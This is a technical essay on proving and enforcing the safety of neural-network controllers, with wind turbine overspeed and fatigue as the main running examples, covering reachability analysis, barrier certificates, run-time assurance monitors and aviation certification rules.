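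x⁺ = 1.2x + u

Without control, u is zero and the deviation grows by 20 percent per step. With the control rule u = −0.7x, the equation becomes x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.7x = 0.5x, so the deviation halves at every step. This line of algebra covers every starting value, whereas simulating a thousand starting values would check only those thousand. If a neural network replaces −0.7x, the equation no longer simplifies this way, so engineers need other ways to reason about all states together.

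### Following a set of states

Reachability analysis follows a set of states instead of one run. Engineers choose a set of starting states and bound the network's output over that set. They use these bounds in the plant equation to find every state that could occur one step later, then repeat the process. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, no run from the starting set can reach one.

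In practice, the computed sets are larger than the true ones. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, point out that exact checking is NP-complete for networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. In other words, nobody knows a method that stays fast for every large network. Fast methods simplify, and the simplest bounds each unit separately. Suppose a network computes

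y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

for x between 0 and 2. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so separate bounds put y between −1 and 2. In fact the two terms are linked through x, and y always lies between 0 and 1.

The same thing happens in the closed loop. If x lies between −1 and 1 and the controller sets u = −0.7x, the next state, 1.2x + u, lies between −0.5 and 0.5. An engineer who ignores that u is negative whenever x is positive, and bounds u separately, gets −0.7 to 0.7. Adding this to the range of 1.2x gives −1.9 to 1.9. Repeating the calculation makes the set 1.9 times as wide at every step, so the controller looks unstable even though it halves every deviation.

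One way to tighten the bounds is to cut the set into pieces. For x between 0.9 and 1, the separate bounds give a next state between 0.38 and 0.57. Twenty pieces of this width cover the whole set and together give −0.57 to 0.57, which is close to the true range. But twenty pieces per variable means 400 pieces for two variables and 64 million for six. Another way is to use bounds that are linear functions of x instead of fixed numbers, which preserves much of the link between x and u. Chaudhury and colleagues use a method of this kind, called CROWN.

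In one of their simulations, a vehicle with three state variables, two for position and one for heading, had to reach a goal while avoiding two obstacles. A linear controller avoided both obstacles in every sampled run, but the computed sets overlapped one obstacle, so this method could not prove the controller safe. A small neural network reached the goal in 24 steps, and its computed sets stayed clear of both obstacles.

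Training can make a controller's properties easier to prove. Chaudhury and colleagues penalised the size of the computed sets during training. In another test, two controllers moved the vehicle almost identically, but the one trained with a stronger penalty had much tighter bounds. A manufacturer that wants a proof should therefore plan for it before training the network.

Reachability analysis can also give a guarantee for unlimited time. In a further test, the set for step 23 lay inside the set for step 22, so a vehicle that enters the step 22 set can never leave it. That set was about 5.5 units long, however, and the goal region only 1 unit, so the proof shows that the vehicle stays near the goal but does not show that it stops there.

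### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

Engineers can also prove a property without following the system through time, by finding a suitable function of its state. A Lyapunov function V, which resembles an energy, shows that the system approaches its target. It must meet two conditions:

- V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else.
- V(x⁺) < V(x) for every state except the target.

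For the one-variable system, V = x² works because V(x⁺) = 0.25x².

A barrier certificate shows that the system never enters an unsafe state, whether or not it approaches a target. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, describe it as a function h that is zero or positive throughout a safe set. For a given controller, it must meet these conditions:

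- h is negative at every unsafe state.
- dh/dt ≥ −α(h) wherever h ≥ 0, where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

At the edge of the safe set, h is zero, so it cannot decrease. If the controller acts in discrete steps, the second condition can be h(x⁺) ≥ 0 whenever h(x) ≥ 0.

For rotor overspeed, the obvious choice is h = ω_max − ω, the distance between the rotor speed and its limit. This fails because the blades need time to turn. A rotor just below the limit may be accelerating so fast that no controller can stop it in time. Suppose that pitching at full speed reduces the rotor's acceleration a by r every second. The rotor will still gain a²/2r before it stops accelerating, so a better choice for an accelerating rotor is

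h = ω_max − ω − a²/2r

If a is 0.04 radians per second squared and r is 0.02, the rotor needs a margin of 0.04 radians per second. A learned controller meets the condition if it always turns the blades fast enough when h reaches zero. A real certificate would need a further margin for gusts, which can increase a at any moment.

Actuator limits are easy to overlook. Wang and colleagues constructed h for a simulated racing car with a standard method that ignores them. The resulting "safe" set included many states from which no controller could have kept the car within its limits.

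Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the largest safe set directly. For each state, it computes how close the system would come to failure under the best possible control. Engineers usually do this on a grid. The grid for the racing car, which has five state variables, had about 159 million points. Wang and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables on standard hardware. The safe set describes what an ideal controller could do, so engineers still have to check the network against it.

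The function h or V may itself be a neural network. Engineers can find it by any method, as long as they check the conditions at every state in the region and not only at sampled ones.

### Where the error bound comes from

No real plant follows x⁺ = 1.2x + u exactly. Let w be the difference between the model and the plant, and suppose it never exceeds 0.1 in either direction. Under the same control rule,

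x⁺ = 0.5x + w, so |x⁺| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.1

From a deviation of 1, this bound falls to 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25, then approaches 0.2. It falls no further because halving 0.2 and adding 0.1 gives 0.2 again. The proof therefore guarantees only convergence to |x| ≤ 0.2. The Lyapunov function gives the same limit, since x² is certain to decrease only while |x| exceeds 0.2.

More generally, if the controller multiplies each deviation by a factor q below 1 and the model error is at most E, the lasting deviation is at most E/(1 − q). With q = 0.5, this limit is twice the model error. With a sluggish controller, where q = 0.95, it is 20 times the model error, so an error of 0.1 would allow a lasting deviation of 2.

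Some properties tolerate more model error than others. If the engineer wants to prove only that a deviation starting within 1 stays within 1, the model error can be as large as 0.5.

The error bound of 0.1 has to come from comparing the model with the real machine, because the algebra works equally well with 0.01 or 10. The comparison must include the whole region the proof covers. If the true equation is x⁺ = 1.25x + u, the error is 0.05x, which stays within 0.1 only while |x| is at most 2. If the true factor is 1.8, the closed loop becomes x⁺ = 1.1x and every deviation grows, even though the proof is still correct for the model.

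Engineers can apply the same methods when the plant model is also a neural network, by passing the set of states through both networks. But then the error bound has to come from data. If a conformal bound covers the largest error in 95 percent of runs, the guarantee also covers only 95 percent of runs. Engineers therefore still need prototype measurements to justify the error bound used in the proof.

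### Networks that drove without crashing

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) shows how easily a model and a simulator can differ. KeYmaera X is a program for proving properties of systems that combine continuous motion with software decisions. A published case study supplied the task, a written specification and a driving simulator called highway-env. A neural network had to drive a car behind another in a single lane without hitting it, and could brake, hold its speed or accelerate.

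The formal model lets the car ahead brake or accelerate freely within its physical limits. The network's car may react at irregular intervals, as long as none exceeds a stated maximum. Let x and v be the position and speed of the network's car, x′ and v′ those of the car ahead, and L the length of a car. The network's car can still avoid a collision by braking now if

x + v²/2b + L < x′ + v′²/2b′

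where b is the braking that it can always achieve and b′ the hardest braking of the car ahead. The formula compares the points at which the two cars would stop. If both travel at 30 metres per second, with b = 4 and b′ = 5 metres per second squared, they need 112.5 and 90 metres to stop. The distance between their positions must therefore exceed L by 22.5 metres. If the network's car may hold its speed for another second before braking, it needs 30 metres more.

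Prebet and colleagues used KeYmaera X to prove that a controller respecting such a condition, including the reaction time, never collides, however long the trip. Each part of the proof took the program less than two minutes. They then used a second tool, NCubeV, to check whether the network might choose an unsafe action in any state where a collision was still avoidable.

The researchers found the first inconsistency before they checked any network. In the simulator's default setting, the "brake" command lowered a target speed instead of applying the brakes. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would receive a new target of 15 and speed up. The specification required braking to slow the car, so the researchers trained their own networks with a direct brake command.

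| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Regions with unsafe decisions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Time to find them | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Simulated crashes in ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Simulated crashes when the car ahead braked hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

Each network had performed flawlessly in its own simulations. The crashes in the table came from runs that started in the regions that NCubeV found. In a separate test, the car ahead braked hard and the network's car had only its minimum braking power. The first network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, although it could have avoided a collision at the start of every run. A monitor that replaced unsafe commands prevented all these crashes.

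Prebet and colleagues traced the first network's faults largely to the simulator. The simulated traffic rarely braked hard, so the network had little chance to learn from emergency stops. The simulator also always gave the car full braking power, although the specification allowed less, and it probably started runs from only a small part of the permitted states.

For the second network, the researchers started 80 percent of the training runs in states where a collision was avoidable. At each control step, a car had a 15 percent chance of beginning an emergency stop. The second network then completed 1,000 test runs behind a hard-braking car without a crash, but NCubeV still found counterexamples. The two networks' figures are not directly comparable, because the second analysis covered up to five cars instead of two. The number of regions also does not measure their size.

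In 181 cases in ordinary traffic and 40 behind a hard-braking car, the network's car crashed even though it braked as hard as it could, which seemed to contradict the proof. The simulator's time step caused these crashes. If a simulator moves a car through each step at the speed it had at the start of the step, a car braking from 30 metres per second travels 1.5 metres too far with ten steps per second, but only 0.15 metres too far with a hundred. A slower car ahead overshoots by less, so the simulated gap shrinks too much. With finer steps, these false crashes disappeared, while almost all the crashes caused by the network's decisions remained. The order-of-accuracy test for simulation codes is meant to expose this kind of numerical error.

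Prebet and colleagues treated the formal model as correct and attributed any disagreement to the simulator. They concede that this isn't always justified, and ask whether they should have built a different model to match the simulator's commands instead of changing the network's commands. The written specification supported their choice, but there may not always be one. The study used no real car, so it cannot show how accurately either the model or the simulator represents one.

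### Repairing a controller that fails

When a proof fails, the manufacturer can retrain the network, but this may introduce new faults elsewhere. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, present a method called ReachECO that changes only selected parts of a controller. It works with controllers that divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and give the same command throughout each cell. The repair has four steps:

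1. The program follows the reachable sets forward until it finds a possible route to an unsafe state.
2. It looks for a safer command at that point. If there is none, it goes back a step and tries again, since a car may already be travelling too fast to stop.
3. It combines all the required changes into one controller, resolving any conflicts between commands for the same cell.
4. It changes those cells and repeats the reachability analysis from the earliest step affected.

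The smallest test was a cruise control with two state variables, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed. Verification and repair took about 2 seconds when the program was given the states from which a collision was unavoidable, and about 19 seconds when it wasn't. The guarantee for all five repaired controllers covered unlimited time. With the same information, retraining the controllers on their failures also led to a proof, but it took 25 seconds and changed the command in 97 percent of the cells, compared with 8 percent for ReachECO.

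Another controller, for a car moving in a plane, behaved safely in 1,000 sampled runs, but the reachability analysis found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO repaired the controller in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, and the controller then passed. Kresse and colleagues acknowledge that some of these cells may never have been dangerous, because the computed sets were larger than the true ones.

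Such a repair would suit the certification of software updates better than retraining does. The manufacturer could list every changed cell, and the certifier could confirm that all other commands are unchanged. The load cases would still need rerunning, because the changed commands may take the turbine into cells it previously avoided.

### Regions verified by sampling

Some methods give up certainty about every state in exchange for a larger region. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) start with a small region that they can certify mathematically from a linear model. They train a network on scenarios from this region, each with a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. They then run random tests to find failures, which they add to the training scenarios. Once the network passes, they enlarge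 the region and repeat the process.

At the end, they can state with confidence 1 − δ that a random scenario from the region has at most probability ε of violating a safety limit or falling short of a stated performance. This bound is related to the 3/n bound but is more elaborate. The region may still contain states from which the controller fails, and the guarantee applies only to runs of a fixed length under the assumed distribution of disturbances.

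The final region was 6.14 times as large as the mathematically certified one for a cart balancing a pole, and 224.04 times as large for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. These ratios compare volumes, so the same increase in width gives a larger ratio when there are more state variables. A cart and pole usually has four state variables and a full quadrotor model twelve. If those numbers apply here, both final regions were only about 1.57 times as wide in each direction as the certified ones, since 1.57⁴ is about 6.1 and 1.57¹² is about 224.

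The guarantee for the small region covers every state in it, under the assumptions of the linear model, while the guarantee for the larger region allows a small probability of failure. Curcio and colleagues also tested their controllers on real hardware, including under strong disturbances, and found that those with larger verified regions transferred better from simulation. A certifier could use such a region as an explicit statement of where the manufacturer has tested a controller, but not as proof that the controller works everywhere in it.

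### From five variables to hundreds

The systems in these studies are small. Kresse and colleagues took a docking task and the equations for their car from the ARCH competition, where researchers compare verification tools for neural-network controllers. They say that relatively low-dimensional systems are common in such benchmarks, and call scaling to larger systems the most important challenge ahead.

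In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) measure how the work grows for systems with random disturbances. They train a network V that must meet four conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least β at every unsafe state.
- V decreases on average as the system moves, until it reaches its goal or an unsafe state.

Since the average of V never rises above 1, the probability that V ever reaches β is at most 1/β. A β of 20 therefore guarantees a success probability of at least 95 percent. To guarantee a failure probability of at most 1 in 2,000, the annual figure behind the IEC standard, β would have to be 2,000. For a family of test systems at the 95 percent level, the program needed the following times:

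| State variables | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

Training a controller and its certificate together for a tilt-rotor aircraft took 23 hours, even though the model had only three state variables. A sampling version of the method handled ten variables in about 94 seconds, but the conditions on V could fail in up to 0.013 percent of the sampled space, and the 1/β guarantee holds only if they are met there too. Kong and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Even a tiny region can matter if the controller steers the system into it.

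In the 2005 comparison, FAST modeled a turbine with up to 18 degrees of freedom. Each degree of freedom has a position and a speed, so the model has 36 state variables before the pitch actuators and the controller's memory are added. Dividing the range of each of these variables into twenty intervals would produce about 7 × 10⁴⁶ cells. The larger ADAMS model had 386 degrees of freedom, or 772 variables.

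Some methods don't need such a grid. Wang and colleagues note that, when the sets have suitable shapes, the computation needed for reachability analysis grows much more slowly with the number of variables. But the excess size of the computed sets can build up from step to step. A ten-minute simulation with a step of 0.0125 seconds has 48,000 steps. If each step made the sets 0.01 percent too wide, and these errors multiplied, the final sets would be about 120 times as wide as they should be.

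Turbulence is also a problem because many proofs assume that the disturbance stays within a fixed bound, while the usual statistical models of wind have no limit. For a mean wind of 12 metres per second with a standard deviation of 2, an engineer might assume speeds between 6 and 18. Normally distributed speeds would fall outside that range 0.27 percent of the time, or about 470 hours in twenty years. A single gust outside the range could push the turbine out of the region covered by the proof, and the guarantee would then no longer apply.

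Wider limits on the wind make the proof too pessimistic, because it must cover the most damaging wind within those limits. That includes a wind that reverses in time with the tower's vibration for the whole run, which real turbulence does not do.

It would be more practical to prove a property of a much smaller model. For overspeed, the model might need only the rotor speed, its acceleration and the blade angle, with tower motion and blade bending treated as part of the disturbance. Engineers could estimate the size of the disturbance from OpenFAST runs and prototype measurements. The proof would cover every state of the small model, but the bound on the disturbance would be based on a limited number of runs.

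### Why fatigue is harder

A proof about safe states shows that the machine cannot enter a forbidden state. Fatigue does not fit this form, because a new tower and an almost worn-out one can have the same bend and speed. To include fatigue, engineers would have to add the accumulated damage D as a state variable and count any D of 1 or more as unsafe.

The model must store unpaired peaks and troughs as well as D, because rainflow counting may pair a peak load with a much earlier trough. Damage never decreases, so if it keeps growing, the turbine cannot stay forever in a set of states that limits damage to a fixed value below 1. The proof would instead have to cover the full design life, about 50 billion steps of 0.0125 seconds.

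Engineers could try to avoid this by proving only that no load cycle exceeds a range S_max. If the turbine goes through at most n cycles, its damage is at most

D ≤ n · S_maxᵐ / C

This formula treats every cycle as if it had the largest possible range. If typical cycles have a quarter of that range, it overestimates the damage by a factor of 256 for steel with m = 4 and about a million for a composite blade with m = 10, so almost any turbine would fail by this estimate.

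Fatigue also depends mostly on how often ordinary winds occur, but a proof for every permitted wind must cover the case where the worst one blows for twenty years. A probabilistic certificate like that of Kong and colleagues fits the problem better, since it could in principle bound the chance that D reaches 1. But D and the stored peaks would add variables to a model that is already far too large. So even a manufacturer that can prove a limit on rotor speed will still have to estimate fatigue from simulated load cases and check it with strain gauges.

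## Limiting a learned controller while it runs

Engineers who cannot prove that a network is safe can still restrict what it does through run-time assurance. The network runs the machine in normal conditions, and a monitor hands control to a conventional controller before the machine reaches a limit. Engineers then have to prove only that the conventional controller and the handover are safe, and these are usually far simpler than the network.

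The arrangement consists of the learned controller, a conventional backup, the monitor and a switch. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup need not do the same job as the learned controller. On a turbine, the network might raise power and reduce blade loads, while the backup only has to keep the rotor below its speed limit.

### When the backup must take over

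The network may stay in control only if, from the present state and allowing for the delay, the backup can still keep the machine within its limits. Let h be the distance to the nearest limit, positive while the machine is safe. The monitor predicts the machine's motion x(t), first under the worst command the network could give during the delay and then under the backup. It leaves the network in control if

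- h(x(t)) ≥ 0 at every moment up to a time T, and
- x(T) lies in a region where the backup can hold the machine indefinitely.

Without the second condition, a prediction could end safely at T with the machine about to cross a limit one second later.

If a rotor with a speed limit of 14.0 rpm gains 0.5 rpm every second, and the brakes start to act 1.2 seconds after the monitor switches, the rotor will gain 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 rpm before the brakes act. The monitor must therefore switch at or below 13.4 rpm.

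That figure assumes that the rotor stops accelerating as soon as the brakes act. But blades take time to turn, and if they reduce the acceleration by 0.5 rpm per second every second, the rotor gains another 0.5²/(2 × 0.5) = 0.25 rpm. This lowers the trigger to 13.15 rpm. If a gust could raise the acceleration to 0.8 rpm per second, the rotor would gain 0.96 rpm before the brakes act and 0.64 rpm afterward, and the trigger would fall to 12.4 rpm. On a turbine with a rated speed of 12.1 rpm, the backup would then take over in many ordinary gusts.

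A monitor that measures acceleration can allow the controller more freedom. When the acceleration is only 0.1 rpm per second, the same calculation gives a trigger of 13.87 rpm, but this trigger is safe only if no gust can arrive during the delay.

### Simplex and the aircraft standard

Control engineers call the basic design the Simplex architecture. It was about twenty years old in 2017, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*. Engineers certify the backup and the decision logic beforehand, but not the advanced controller. Phan, Grosu and colleagues note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) that the backup in the traditional version never gives up control once it has taken over. Their version can return control to the neural network and retrain it on the commands that caused the switch. This retraining brings back the problem of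 a controller that changes after approval.

The US Air Force already uses the idea to protect F-16 pilots, who can lose consciousness in hard manoeuvres. In this case, the pilot takes the place of the unverified controller. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, an automatic system rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up, then returns control to the pilot.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) applies the same architecture mainly to uncrewed aircraft. ASTM, a standards organisation, first approved it in 2017. The practice uses two boundaries. The aircraft must never cross the outer one, and the whole arrangement has failed if it does. When the aircraft reaches the inner one, the monitor selects a recovery function, ASTM's term for the backup. In the rotor example, the outer boundary is 14.0 rpm and the inner one is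 13.4 rpm.

Designers must account for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. They must also work out where the arrangement is effective:

coverage = (states where a monitor can detect the problem) ∩ (states where a backup can recover)

If a turbine's monitor works in any wind but engineers have shown that the backup works only up to 25 metres per second, the system's coverage ends at that speed. ASTM requires designers to keep the system within its coverage.

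F3269 also adds a component that checks sensor data before the monitor and backup use them. Even a good backup would start too late if the rotor-speed sensor read 1 rpm too low, because a trigger set at 13.4 rpm would not fire until the rotor reached 14.4 rpm.

### A pilot who tried to break the limits

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a related method on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. They flew 14 scenarios on five flights in September 2024. A human pilot took the place of the unverified controller and tried to cross limits on altitude, position and load factor (the g-force on the aircraft).

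The backup was a level 180-degree turn. The software repeatedly predicted this turn from the aircraft's present state and found the smallest margin h along the way. Instead of switching abruptly, it blended the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) · pilot + λ · backup, with λ = e^(−βh)

Far from a limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot has control. It rises to 1 at the edge of the region from which the turn still works, where the backup has full control. The constant β sets how close to the limit the backup starts to take control.

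The choice of backup determines how early the backup must act. A level turn at speed V and bank angle φ has a radius of V²/(g · tan φ). At 200 metres per second and 60 degrees, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres, so an aircraft flying straight at a boundary must start turning at least that far away. A steeper turn needs less room but puts more load on the pilot. In one test the aircraft banked to 75 degrees, which takes 3.9 g in level flight, just under the limit of 4 g.

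The aircraft stayed between its floor of 18,700 feet and its ceiling of 22,700 feet and did not cross the position boundary, but the measured load factor exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. The software kept its commands within the limit, but the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. Singletary and colleagues say a margin on the command or a better actuator model could remove the overshoots. Under ASTM's definition, an overshoot past the outer limit would be a failure, so a designer who needs to guarantee that the load factor stays within 4 g has to limit commands to less than 4 g.

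The prediction used a model with only eight state variables and no wind. It followed a single path under the backup instead of computing over a grid of states, so the method can handle more variables than the grid-based search for the largest safe set. A pilot who deliberately tries to exceed the limits is a demanding test, but a network can send erratic commands much faster than a person can move a stick.

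### Networks under supervision

In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) used a filter to supervise networks that had learned in simulation to fly around a spacecraft and inspect it. Small drones in a caged laboratory reproduced the motion at reduced scale. The filter changed each command only as much as needed to meet the conditions of several barrier certificates, such as staying at least 10 metres from the spacecraft and below 1 metre per second along each axis.

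The networks had not trained with these limits. In a run based on simulated positions, the filter often intervened to enforce the speed limits. The network inspected fewer points than without the filter, but used less fuel.

When the researchers fed the drone's measured position back to the software, noise in the measurements made the network's thrust commands jump back and forth. The drone drifted towards a wall until a separate laboratory safety system intervened. In another run, a conventional controller steered straight for the spacecraft. The filter prevented a full collision course, but the simulated spacecraft still went inside the 10-metre limit and then hovered around it. Dunlap and colleagues suggest certificates that allow for such disturbances, which in effect means giving the limit a margin as wide as the error in the measurements and the model.

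Learned controllers also flew a much larger aircraft, the uncrewed XQ-58A, in July 2023. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes the preparations for those flights. Software clipped the networks' commands and disabled the network if the aircraft exceeded its speed or altitude limits. The aircraft then levelled automatically and control passed to a remote pilot, who could also disable the network at any time.

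The safety team assumed that the network could do anything at any moment and looked for cases that these measures would miss. They found that the command limits did not prevent unsafe combinations of commands. The team also could not easily change the speed and altitude limits, so they could only test the automatic shutdown by flying to the actual limits. Bowers and Thomas judge the safety measures effective but imperfect, and recommend doing this kind of analysis during design.

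### What the certifier would examine

With run-time assurance, the claim that the rotor never exceeds 14.0 rpm depends on the backup, the monitor and the switch rather than on the network. Certifiers already know how to examine such components. The backup can be an ordinary PI controller with a table of gains.

Engineers would need to start each load case at the trigger, with the blades at the worst angle and the wind rising, and check that the backup recovers. During the delay before the backup takes over, they would replace the network's output with the most harmful command the actuators allow. If the turbine passes, the result holds for any network, including one the manufacturer retrains later. ASTM lists easier upgrades after certification among the benefits of its practice.

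A second simulation code is useful here because the trigger is calculated from a model. If one code gives 13.4 rpm and another 13.1, the designer should use the lower value until measurements show which is more accurate. On the prototype, engineers could temporarily set the trigger to 11 rpm and test the handover at a harmless speed, which the XQ-58A team could not do.

The handover itself can cause a jolt. Suppose the blades stand at 8 degrees when a PI controller takes over, but its accumulated error corresponds to 3 degrees. It would immediately turn the blades 5 degrees the wrong way. Engineers avoid this by setting the accumulated error at the moment of the switch to

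∫e dt = (β − K_P · e)/K_I

where β is the present blade angle, so that the first command matches it. ASTM requires designers to prevent harmful jumps of this kind.

The monitor can be complex. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) warns that the decision to switch may itself require judgement under uncertainty, perhaps even machine learning, and may then be at least as hard to assure as the original function. The decision is much harder for an aircraft that has to recognise an obstacle in a camera image than for a turbine that can measure its rotor speed directly.

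Some designs don't require a proof that the backup controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation, and uses neural networks to prevent collisions in simulated groups of F-16s. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the general principle. The computer predicts what the backup will do and stores the latest safe trajectory, which the machine follows if the computer can't find a new one. This widens the choice of backups, but the certifier has to trust the prediction model and the computer's speed more.

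### How this differs from turbine protection

A turbine's protection system already overrides normal control, and run-time assurance would form a layer inside it. If the protection system stops the turbine at 14.0 rpm, a trigger at 13.4 rpm lets the backup controller try to slow the rotor first. If it succeeds, the turbine keeps producing power, and nobody has to investigate the cause of a shutdown before restarting it.

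The software monitor and the protection system should not share hardware, since the monitor may run on the same computer as the network. A monitor that prevents most overspeeds also makes an undetected fault in the protection system less likely to matter. But ASTM advises designers not to use run-time assurance, such as this monitor, to make up for poor design.

### Checking a certificate in operation

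A neural network used as a barrier certificate may be too large to check over the whole state space. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) check only the part of the space that the machine could soon reach. With six variables and 100 grid points per variable, a grid over the whole space has a trillion points, while a short path through it needs only about a hundred.

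At each step, the monitor uses a model of the machine and its actuator limits to bound the states the machine could reach within a chosen time. If that set includes an unsafe state, the monitor checks the certificate near the boundary of the safe region. This check is fairly easy for ReLU networks, because the network is linear within each of many small pieces of the state space. If the certificate fails in any relevant piece, the monitor triggers the backup.

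If a backup needs h seconds and the monitor reads the state every ε seconds, each check must cover the next 2ε + h seconds and finish within ε seconds. With readings every 0.1 seconds and a backup that needs 5 seconds, each check must cover the next 5.2 seconds.

Henzinger and colleagues tried this in a simulation of one satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a control step of 0.1 seconds. A conventional check of one certificate with eight layers of 16 units had not finished after two hours. The monitor averaged less than 16 milliseconds per step, even when it looked 20 seconds ahead. A certifier would also want to know the monitor's longest time for a step, since one late check could delay the backup.

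Another certificate, with sixteen layers, had already failed the conventional check. The monitor flagged it in 5 of 323 runs when it checked 4 seconds ahead, and in 181 when it checked 20 seconds ahead. A certificate that is wrong somewhere can therefore still be valid along many routes. But a warning means only that the certificate fails somewhere the satellite might go, so checking further ahead also causes more unnecessary interventions. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the backup may still act too late if the machine is already close to the boundary.

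### The cost of intervening

Every handover changes the loads. The blades may pitch back and forth every few seconds if the network speeds the rotor up to 13.4 rpm, the backup slows it to 13.3 rpm, and the network then takes over again. Switching between two controllers at the wrong times can make a machine unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. Blending does not entirely remove the problem. The VISTA still bounced gently near its altitude limits while the pilot pushed against them.

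Designers can, for example, require the rotor to stay below 12.6 rpm for a minute before the network regains control. This reduces switching but leaves the turbine under the backup controller for longer, which reduces any benefit from the network.

Interventions are more of a problem if the backup can only stop the turbine, because each one adds a shutdown. DTU's fatigue calculation allows for 1,100 shutdowns a year, and a monitor that stopped the turbine once a day would add a third to that number. The designer must therefore estimate how often the monitor will intervene, which depends on the network, and include those shutdowns in the load calculation.

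### Damage within the limits

A monitor that checks only the present state cannot protect against fatigue. Suppose it allows a bending moment of up to 100 MN·m at the tower base. The moment swings between 50 and 70 MN·m under the backup controller and between 45 and 75 under the network. Neither comes near the limit, so the monitor never intervenes, but the network's cycles are 1.5 times as large. For steel with a fatigue exponent of 4, damage builds up about five times as fast (1.5⁴). A tower that would last twenty years under the backup would last about four under the network.

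The network that Didier and colleagues tested in a wave basin added to tower fatigue but held the generator speed more closely than the PI controller did, so an overspeed monitor would have been unlikely to trigger.

Bowers and Thomas found a similar gap on the XQ-58A. The command limits did not account for earlier commands, so the network could have sent a growing oscillation without any single command being too large. None of the flight and laboratory tests described here limited accumulated fatigue.

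A slower monitor could do so. It would count load cycles from strain gauges, add up the damage and compare the total with a yearly allowance. Fatigue builds up gradually, so a daily check would be fast enough. If the backup used 80 percent of the allowance and the network in the example about 405 percent, the network could run for a fraction f of the time, where

4.05f + 0.8(1 − f) = 1

which gives f ≈ 0.06. The tower would be safe, but the network would be almost useless. Strain gauges also drift and cover only a few places, so engineers would have to estimate the damage elsewhere with a model. It is better to find such a network in the load calculation, before anyone installs it.

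### Machines that cannot simply stop

Turbines suit run-time assurance because they can usually shut down quickly and wait, whereas an aircraft can't stop in the air. The VISTA's level turn works only while there is room to turn, and the XQ-58A's recovery ends with a remote pilot in control, which requires a working radio link. ASTM therefore allows recovery functions that keep the aircraft operating with reduced abilities, as well as ones that only make it safe.

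Stopping a floating turbine does not always make it safe, because the platform keeps moving in the waves after the rotor has slowed, and the sudden loss of thrust may set it swinging. If the platform is already moving heavily under the network's control, a shutdown at the wrong moment could increase the load on the tower. The monitor would then have to act on the platform's motion as well as the rotor's speed, and engineers would have to show that the backup can recover from every combination of motion and speed that the trigger allows.

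## Rules for learned components in aviation, road vehicles and energy

A monitor and a backup can limit the harm a network does, but regulators still have to decide what evidence they want about the network itself. Aviation authorities have written the most about trained components. The new United Nations rules for self-driving vehicles focus on test results and the simulator that produces many of them. In wind energy, DNV has published general guidance on AI, but there are no known rules specific to learned turbine controllers.

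### Tracing and coverage in airborne software

Most airborne software has to meet DO-178C, a joint standard from the US organisation RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE. Each piece of software gets a level according to the worst effect an error could have. Level A is for errors that could destroy the aircraft, level C for errors that significantly reduce safety margins, and level D for minor effects.

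Testing alone could never justify software at level A. The usual limit for a catastrophic failure on a large airliner is about one in a billion flight hours, and by the 3/n rule engineers would need three billion failure-free hours to demonstrate it. DO-178C relies instead on how developers write and check the software. They trace each requirement to the code that implements it and look for code that no requirement explains. They also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute. At level C the tests must run every statement, and at level B they must also take every branch.

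Suppose one requirement is that the controller must turn the blades out of the wind if the rotor exceeds 13.4 rpm. An engineer can point to the line of code that does this. A test at 12 rpm does not run that line, so the coverage report shows a gap, and the engineer either adds a test or finds code that should not be there.

The code of a trained network is mostly a loop that multiplies inputs by weights, adds constants and applies a simple function. An engineer can trace a requirement to the loop but not to any particular weight. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that a single test can run the whole program, so one arbitrary input can produce 100 percent coverage. Changing a weight from 0.3 to −3 might make the controller behave quite differently, but coverage would still be 100 percent. Traditional tracing and coverage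 checks can find a mistake in the loop, but they give almost no information about the weights.

Engineers could instead record which units of the network switch on during testing. But a few tests can switch every unit on and off while trying very few of the possible combinations, of which 64 ReLU units have up to 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

### Learning assurance

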